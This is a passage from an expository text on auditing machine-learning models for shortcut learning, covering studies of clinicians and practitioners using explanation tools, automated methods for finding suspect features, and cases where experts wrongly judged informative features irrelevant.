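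A later experiment suggests that the plots themselves can discourage careful checking. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, randomly assigned 119 practitioners to use one of four explanation tools or ordinary code. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions about the same kind of income model.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
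| Graphs from an additive model | 44% | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP plots | 42% | 4.6 minutes |
| Interactive dashboard | 41% | 3.3 minutes |
| Interactive "what-if" tool | 42% | 4.6 minutes |

The researchers attribute the gap to people settling for the first plausible answer. The design may exaggerate the gap, because each question included a wrong answer that looked right at a glance on the plots. People who were less confident in their answers and suspected errors in the data tended to score higher. The experiment measures how carefully people read explanations, not how many shortcuts they miss, because no question asked them to find one.

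### Clinicians shown a biased model

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some cases came with a prediction from an AI model. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas on the X-ray that the model had supposedly used.

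Some of the models were biased on purpose. One predicted a high risk of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia.

| What the clinician saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
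| Biased model with heatmap | about −9 points |

The last figure comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Although the heatmaps highlighted the irrelevant areas, they recovered at most a small part of the lost accuracy. This addresses a gap in the dog-breed study, because these participants knew the subject and the shortcut was plainly visible.

The clinicians, however, were diagnosing patients rather than auditing the model, and each saw only six AI predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). An expert who reviews hundreds of heatmaps from one model solely to find faults has a better chance of noticing that they keep highlighting bone. The result is still a reason not to release an unaudited model on the assumption that its users will catch shortcuts from the explanations.

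Clinicians sometimes object without being prompted. In a prescribing study, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), several users remarked that the variables listed as important did not seem physiologically plausible. A list of named variables is probably easier to question than a heatmap, since the clinician doesn't have to work out what a coloured patch represents. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) found that explanations made some health professionals rely on the model too much by confirming what they already believed, but they also reduced automatic trust in it and gave only limited help in understanding its weaknesses.

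Recent work has not changed this picture much. A review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding attribution maps raised it to 88.5%, but this second increase was not statistically significant. The study tested the value of explanations for a working model, so it does not measure whether the surgeons would have noticed a faulty one.

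### Searching for candidates automatically

People miss shortcuts when they look through explanations one at a time, so software can help by sorting the cases first, for example by grouping similar explanations. The auditor computes an attribution map for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to the same size, clusters them and looks at a few examples from each cluster. A pattern in a small share of the images is much easier to see when those images are side by side. When Lapuschkin and colleagues did this in their 2019 study, the horse pictures whose maps highlighted the copyright tag formed their own clusters.

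Clustering works best when the shortcut appears in a similar place each time. Faults in the maps also affect the clusters. A conspicuous watermark can produce a cluster even if the model ignores it, and a blurred background may not produce one.

Another method, ACE, looks for concepts instead, so nobody has to name them beforehand. It cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and tests each group with TCAV. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step on their planted signals, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. If the tag and the hand end up in the same segment, ACE cannot test the tag separately.

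A third option is to ignore explanations and search for groups of cases with unusually many errors. Take the two-hospital model that uses both the shadow and the hospital, and suppose that it reports illness when the predicted risk exceeds 50%. It then flags only patients at hospital A who have a shadow:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 24 of 120 (20%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
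| Well patients flagged | 56 of 280 (20%) | 0 of 570 (0%) |
| All errors | 80 of 400 (20%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |

A search by total errors would identify hospital A, but a search by missed illness would identify hospital B, where the model misses every ill patient, so the auditor should search for each type of error separately. If nobody recorded the hospital, the software can cluster the images by the network's internal state and compare error rates between clusters. Someone then has to look at the cluster with the highest error rate and work out that its images come from the same hospital.

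An error search can find a shortcut only if the shortcut sometimes fails in the available data. Adebayo and colleagues put the tag on the X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. On data marked this way, a model that relies on the tag classifies those children correctly, so no group has an unusually high error rate. Clustering the maps might still reveal the tag, which is a good reason to use both methods.

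Searching many groups also produces false leads. If the software tests 1,000 groups at the 5% significance level, about 50 will look unusual by chance even if the true error rate is the same everywhere. The auditor should check that the worst groups still have high error rates on new cases before asking experts to explain them. A high error rate may also have a cause other than a shortcut, such as a disease that is difficult to diagnose in young children.

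These methods reduce thousands of cases to a short list, but a person still has to identify what the cases in a group have in common and decide whether the model should rely on it. As with blind ratings, experts should describe each group before they learn why the software selected it.

### Testing the reviewers

An auditor who finds nothing needs to know whether the reviewers would have noticed a shortcut if there had been one. To find out, the auditor can train a second model with a planted shortcut, mix its explanations with the real model's, and count how many reviewers object. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a related check of an insulin-dosing system, in which researchers shuffled the contributions listed for each feature in 10 cases and did not tell the doctors that these explanations were false.

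An auditor can also use the detection rate to estimate how many reviewers are needed. If each reviewer has a 4 in 11 chance of noticing a fault, as with the planted ages, five reviewers working separately have a 90% chance that at least one will notice it. If each has a 1 in 11 chance, as with the duplicated job categories, the five have only a 38% chance. These figures assume that reviewers miss faults independently, which is optimistic if they share the same training. The auditor also has to follow up an objection raised by only one reviewer, because a majority vote would usually discard it.

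The planted shortcut should be about as easy to notice as the ones the auditor is worried about. Reviewers who spot a large hospital tag may still miss a difference in blur or brightness between two scanners.

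## When the expert is wrong about what is irrelevant

Reviewers who notice every planted shortcut may also object to features that carry real information. They flag such a feature just as they would a shortcut or a suppressor variable. If the auditor deletes it, the model becomes less accurate and the experts miss a chance to learn something. Experts can make this mistake because they don't know the biology or how the records came about, or because they can't see a pattern that a computer can measure.

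### The tissue around a breast tumour

Pathologists grade breast cancer by three features of the epithelial cells that make up the tumour: whether they form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei look, and how often they divide. This scheme goes back to 1928. A pathologist who used it to list the features that should matter would leave out the stroma, the supporting tissue around the tumour.

In *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival* (2011), Beck, Sangoi and colleagues used a computer to measure 6,642 features in epithelial and stromal tissue. They fitted a logistic regression to the five-year survival of 248 patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute and tested it on 286 patients from Vancouver General Hospital. When they refitted the model to resamples of the Dutch data, 11 features, eight epithelial and three stromal, had coefficients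 reliably different from zero. They then built a model from each group of features and used each model to divide the Vancouver patients into high and low risk.

| Features in the model | P-value for the difference in survival |
|---|---|
| Three stromal | 0.004 |
| Eight epithelial | 0.02 |
| All 11 | 0.003 |

The stroma therefore carries information about survival. Beck and colleagues also call the stromal model the stronger predictor, but the two P-values don't establish that. The stromal model put 122 patients in the high-risk group, compared with 69 for the epithelial model, and this difference alone affects the P-values.

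One of the stromal features adds up the lowest green values in each stretch of stroma. It falls to zero when the stroma contains dark spots such as the nuclei of inflammatory cells, which earlier research had linked to poor outcomes. But the feature would have looked like an artefact in a ranking, because an expert could reasonably suspect that it measured the dye on the slide.

The Vancouver result makes the dye a less likely explanation, but the test was not fully independent. The researchers trained the software that separates epithelium from stroma on images from both hospitals, though their survival analysis excluded the 42 Vancouver patients whose images they used. When they trained the software on Dutch images alone, the model no longer predicted survival significantly in Vancouver. They attributed this to the software needing more varied examples. No test has yet confirmed the finding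 at a hospital that contributed no data to the model.

### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Doctors grade arthritis on knee X-rays from 0 to 4, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. If so, the X-ray should contain no further information about it.

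Researchers tested this with data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study that collected X-rays and pain scores. They trained a neural network on 2,877 patients to predict the pain in each knee from the image, and tested it on another 1,295. Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the standard grade reduced this gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and the network for 43% (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%). Neither predicted an individual's pain well (R² was 0.10 for the grade and 0.16 for the network).

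The network must detect something other than race, because its prediction remained almost as informative after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education. But it may also recognise a patient's race from the X-ray and predict more pain for Black patients, which could account for some of the 43%.

A network trained without any Black patients is a better check because it could not have learned that they report more pain. It still accounted for roughly a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but mixed groups accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers think the mixed groups helped because they included a wider range of knees, though recognition of race could also have contributed.

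The researchers also left each of the five clinics out of the training data in turn, and the network still did better than the grade at the clinic left out. This is evidence against the network using a shortcut based on a clinic's equipment. Nobody yet knows which features of the knee the network uses.

### The time of a blood test

Some variables have no biological connection to the outcome but record what hospital staff were doing. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. For each kind, they used either the test's result or its timing to predict whether patients would be alive three years later. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's last such test. The timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of the 174 tests where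 either one helped (68%).

Among patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 am, 85.4% survived for three years. At 4 pm, 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count survived that long, as did 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. The hour itself does the patient no harm, and a blood specialist would probably say that it should not matter. But a patient who has blood taken at 4 am is usually already in the hospital or has a worried doctor. Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting explained some, but not all, of the pattern.

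The number of tests carries similar information. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in the sickest group they compared had laboratory results on about five times as many days as patients in the healthiest group.

Staff know the hour when they order a test, so a model that uses it does not break the timing rule for leakage. Whether the hour remains a good predictor depends on hospital practice. Suppose, using an invented split, that 80% of patients with a normal count at 4 am are there for routine tests and 10% of them die within three years, while the other 20% are urgent cases and 33% of them die. The overall death rate is then 14.6%, as in the Boston data. If the hospital moves its routine tests to 6 am, only the urgent cases remain at 4 am, and the model still predicts a 14.6% risk for them,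 less than half the true figure. Agniel and colleagues warn that such a model might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, and that developers should update it as practice changes.

Whether a model's use of a variable is legitimate also depends on who will use the prediction. A prediction based on doctors' concern can help a hospital manager forecast demand for beds, but the doctors would learn little from it because they already know they are concerned. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, describe a doctor who suspects a serious condition, orders a test, and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model may still predict a high risk because the test was ordered. If the doctor responds by ordering more tests, the data no longer resemble those the model learned from.

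*Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle* (Nakayama, Matos and colleagues, 2024) gives a hospital chaplain's blessing as an example of leakage in a model that predicts death. But if the blessing took place before the prediction, it is more like the 4 am blood test, because it shows that someone already expected the patient to die. The model could legitimately use it, but the staff would learn nothing new from it.

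One way to measure the value of such variables is to build a model from them alone. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used 42.9 million hospital admissions and gave their model only demographic details, information from admission and the charges for the first day, with no test results. Its AUC for death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full medical records. The comparison is rough because the two models covered different patients and hospitals. The researchers suggest that a model should beat such a baseline before anyone claims it can guide doctors.

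Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, made a cleaner comparison. Their model used the laboratory results of 3,905 cancer patients to predict which complications doctors would record over the next two years, and had an average AUC of 0.734. A model given only the number of measurements and the period they covered scored 0.649. The pattern of testing is therefore quite informative by itself, but this does not show how much the full model relies on it. The researchers had limited that reliance by filling in missing results, so that the model's inputs did not show which tests a doctor had ordered at each visit.

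### Sex in the retina and race in X-rays

Experts may also call a variable irrelevant because they believe the image contains no information about it. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling men from women in photographs of the back of the eye. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that learned to do this. It trained on 84,743 photographs and had an AUC of 0.93. On 252 photographs from another eye centre, it was right 78.6% of the time.

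Some of the differences are measurable. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a regression on known features of the eye identified the sex of young adults with an AUC of 0.78. In women, the optic disc was more oval, one of the arteries ran closer to the centre of vision, and the image was greener and bluer. The ophthalmologists were wrong partly because they assumed that small differences in familiar features carried no information about sex.

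How networks identify race is harder to explain. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, networks identified patients' race from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 within groups of similar body mass index, while body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. For mammograms, the AUC was 0.81 using the images and 0.61 using breast density and age together. Body mass index, breast density and age therefore account for little of the networks' ability.

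Nakayama and colleagues discuss both abilities as shortcuts. Their concern is legitimate because a diagnostic model could use a patient's sex or race without anyone noticing. But these networks were trained to predict sex or race. A network trained to detect pneumonia from the same images may ignore that information, as a face network did in the study by Achara and colleagues.

An auditor can test for reliance on race by comparing a diagnostic model's outputs for patients of different races who have the same diagnosis and severity. This test can mislead if the measure of severity is incomplete. In the knee study, the network's predictions differed by race even among patients with the same standard grade. An auditor who trusted the grade might have concluded that the network was using race as a shortcut, but at least part of the difference came from damage that the grade misses.

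### Receptor markers and breast cancer subtypes

Experts may also disagree about whether a feature belongs in a model because they disagree about the model's task. In *Auditing shortcut learning and misclassification in artificial intelligence-based breast cancer genomic subtyping*, Borges (2026) examined a model that predicts a breast tumour's subtype, which a test called PAM50 assigns from the activity of 50 genes. The model was a logistic regression fitted to data from 691 patients. Its five inputs were age, tumour stage and the presence or absence of three receptors (oestrogen, progesterone and HER2).

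Borges changed one input at a time and recorded the average change in the predicted probabilities. Switching HER2 from negative to positive raised the probability of the "HER2-enriched" subtype by 29 percentage points. Switching the progesterone receptor to positive lowered the probability of the "basal-like" subtype by 34 points. Borges concluded that the model used these two markers as shortcuts in place of the genetic signal.

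The experiment shows that the model relies on the markers, but calling this a "shortcut" is not justified. The model had no gene data to neglect in favour of the markers. Borges accepts that both markers have a biological link to the subtypes. Doctors use them to estimate a tumour's subtype when they have no gene test, and the genes for both receptors are among the 50 that PAM50 measures. The study also used only one dataset, so there is no evidence that the association fails elsewhere. Borges suggests an alarm for when HER2 status persistently moves the prediction by more than 25 points, but this model would trigger it even when working correctly.

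More surprisingly, the oestrogen receptor changed the probabilities by no more than about one point, although a breast cancer specialist would expect it to matter a good deal. This is probably because tumours with one hormone receptor usually have the other, so the regression could use the progesterone receptor for both. If specialists had filled in a form beforehand, they would probably have flagged the oestrogen receptor and passed the two markers that Borges flagged.

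A narrower but fair criticism is that this model will tend to misclassify tumours whose receptors and gene test point to different subtypes. Presenting its output as a genetic result would also be misleading. To look for a real shortcut, an auditor could train a model on both the genes and the markers, then check which its predictions follow when the two disagree.

### Reasons found after the fact

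These cases don't justify giving every surprising feature the benefit of the doubt, because an expert who sees a strong effect can usually think of a reason for it. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* gives an example from intensive care, where patients' blood glucose appeared to rise and fall over 24 hours. Researchers first attributed this to the body clock, which was plausible because the body regulates glucose differently by day and by night. Researchers later traced at least part of the pattern to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

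A true finding can have the same kind of explanation. Daphne Koller, one of the researchers on the breast tumour study, said in Scientific American's *Computerized Pathologist Grades Breast Tumors and Predicts Outcomes* that the result "tells us that cancer really is an ecosystem". Patients in that study did better if the stroma formed large separate regions, and the researchers noted that this resembles normal breast tissue. If those patients had done worse, someone could have pointed to the scar-like areas that form in some tumours, which earlier research had also linked to prognosis. The explanation may be right, but it adds little evidence because the opposite result would have had one too.

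An expert's reason for why a feature matters is stronger evidence the more often experts find reasons for genuine features than for spurious ones. If they find one for 95% of genuine features and 80% of spurious ones (invented figures), hearing a reason multiplies the odds that the feature is genuine by only 95/80, or about 1.2. A correct prediction made in advance is stronger evidence. If experts correctly predict the direction of 90% of genuine effects and, by luck, 50% of spurious ones, a correct prediction multiplies the odds by 1.8. This is one purpose of having experts record their expectations before they see the model's ranking.

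### How many flags are right

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged feature really is spurious. Let s be the share of spurious features among those the experts review, h the share of spurious features they flag, and e the share of legitimate features they flag by mistake. Then

P(spurious | flagged) = s·h / [ s·h + (1 − s)·e ]

Suppose the model relies on 200 features, 10 of which are spurious, and an expert flags 80% of the spurious features and 10% of the legitimate ones. The expert then raises 8 correct flags and 19 false ones, so only 30% of the flags are right. The next table keeps h at 80% and varies the other two quantities.

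| Legitimate features flagged by mistake | 1% of features are spurious | 5% are spurious | 20% are spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 68% | 91% |
| 10% | 7% | 30% | 67% |
| 30% | 3% | 12% | 40% |

When few features are spurious, reducing false flags improves the share of correct flags more than reducing missed ones. If 5% of features are spurious, raising the hit rate h from 80% to 100% increases that share only from 30% to 34%, whereas keeping h at 80% and cutting the false-flag rate e from 10% to 2% increases it to 68%.

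Experts' error rates in practice are probably not small. The two legal experts who judged phrases from tribunal rulings agreed on 73% of them. At least one expert was wrong about each of the rest, so their average error rate was at least 13.5%. In the intensive-care study, clinicians seem to have been wrong about half of the 12 rules with the largest disagreements, including those about old age and blood urea. Planting features of both kinds would let an auditor estimate h and e directly.

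Asking a second expert helps only if the two make different mistakes. In the example with 200 features, two experts with independent errors would both flag about 6 of the spurious features and 2 of the legitimate ones, so 77% of their shared flags would be right. If they had learned the same wrong rule, as pathologists trained on the same grading scheme might, they would flag the same legitimate features, and the share of correct flags would not rise above the original 30%.

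Suppose a follow-up test implicates 90% of spurious features and 10% of legitimate ones, and its errors are unrelated to the expert's. A flagged feature then has a 79% chance of being spurious if the test implicates it, and less than a 5% chance if it doesn't.

If no such test is possible, the decision depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Deleting all 27 flagged features removes 8 spurious ones and 19 legitimate ones. This is worthwhile only if, on average, keeping a spurious feature does more than 2.4 times as much harm as losing a legitimate one.

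The average can hide who is harmed. Using the knee network's score in place of the standard grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that met a simulated standard for knee replacement from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decide. If an auditor discarded the score as a race shortcut, those patients would lose any benefit from it.

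### Evidence that should overrule an expert

An expert's objection to a feature usually implies a prediction. If the feature only reflects the dye on a slide, it should stop predicting survival when another laboratory prepares the slides. The auditor can ask the expert to state the prediction, agree beforehand on what result would settle the question, and then test the feature on data in which the suspected cause is absent. If the feature still improves predictions there, the auditor should keep it.

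A high score on held-out data from the same source is not enough to show that the expert is wrong, since models that used the patient ID in the KDD Cup also scored well on such data. Testing at more hospitals helps only if those hospitals differ in the respect that worries the expert. Results from a hundred hospitals that all send asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care would not show that it is safe to send those patients home.

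The auditor does not need to know why a feature works. Beck and colleagues had no biological explanation for their third stromal feature, which measures how much of the border of one type of nucleus touches another. Deleting it for lack of an explanation would be a mistake if it continued to predict survival at new hospitals. But without an explanation, nobody can predict when it will stop working, so it needs closer monitoring than a feature that experts understand.

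Predictive evidence cannot answer some objections. If an expert says that staff enter a code only after the patient has left, the database's timestamps will show whether that is true. Better accuracy also does not refute the objection that using a patient's race would be unfair or illegal.
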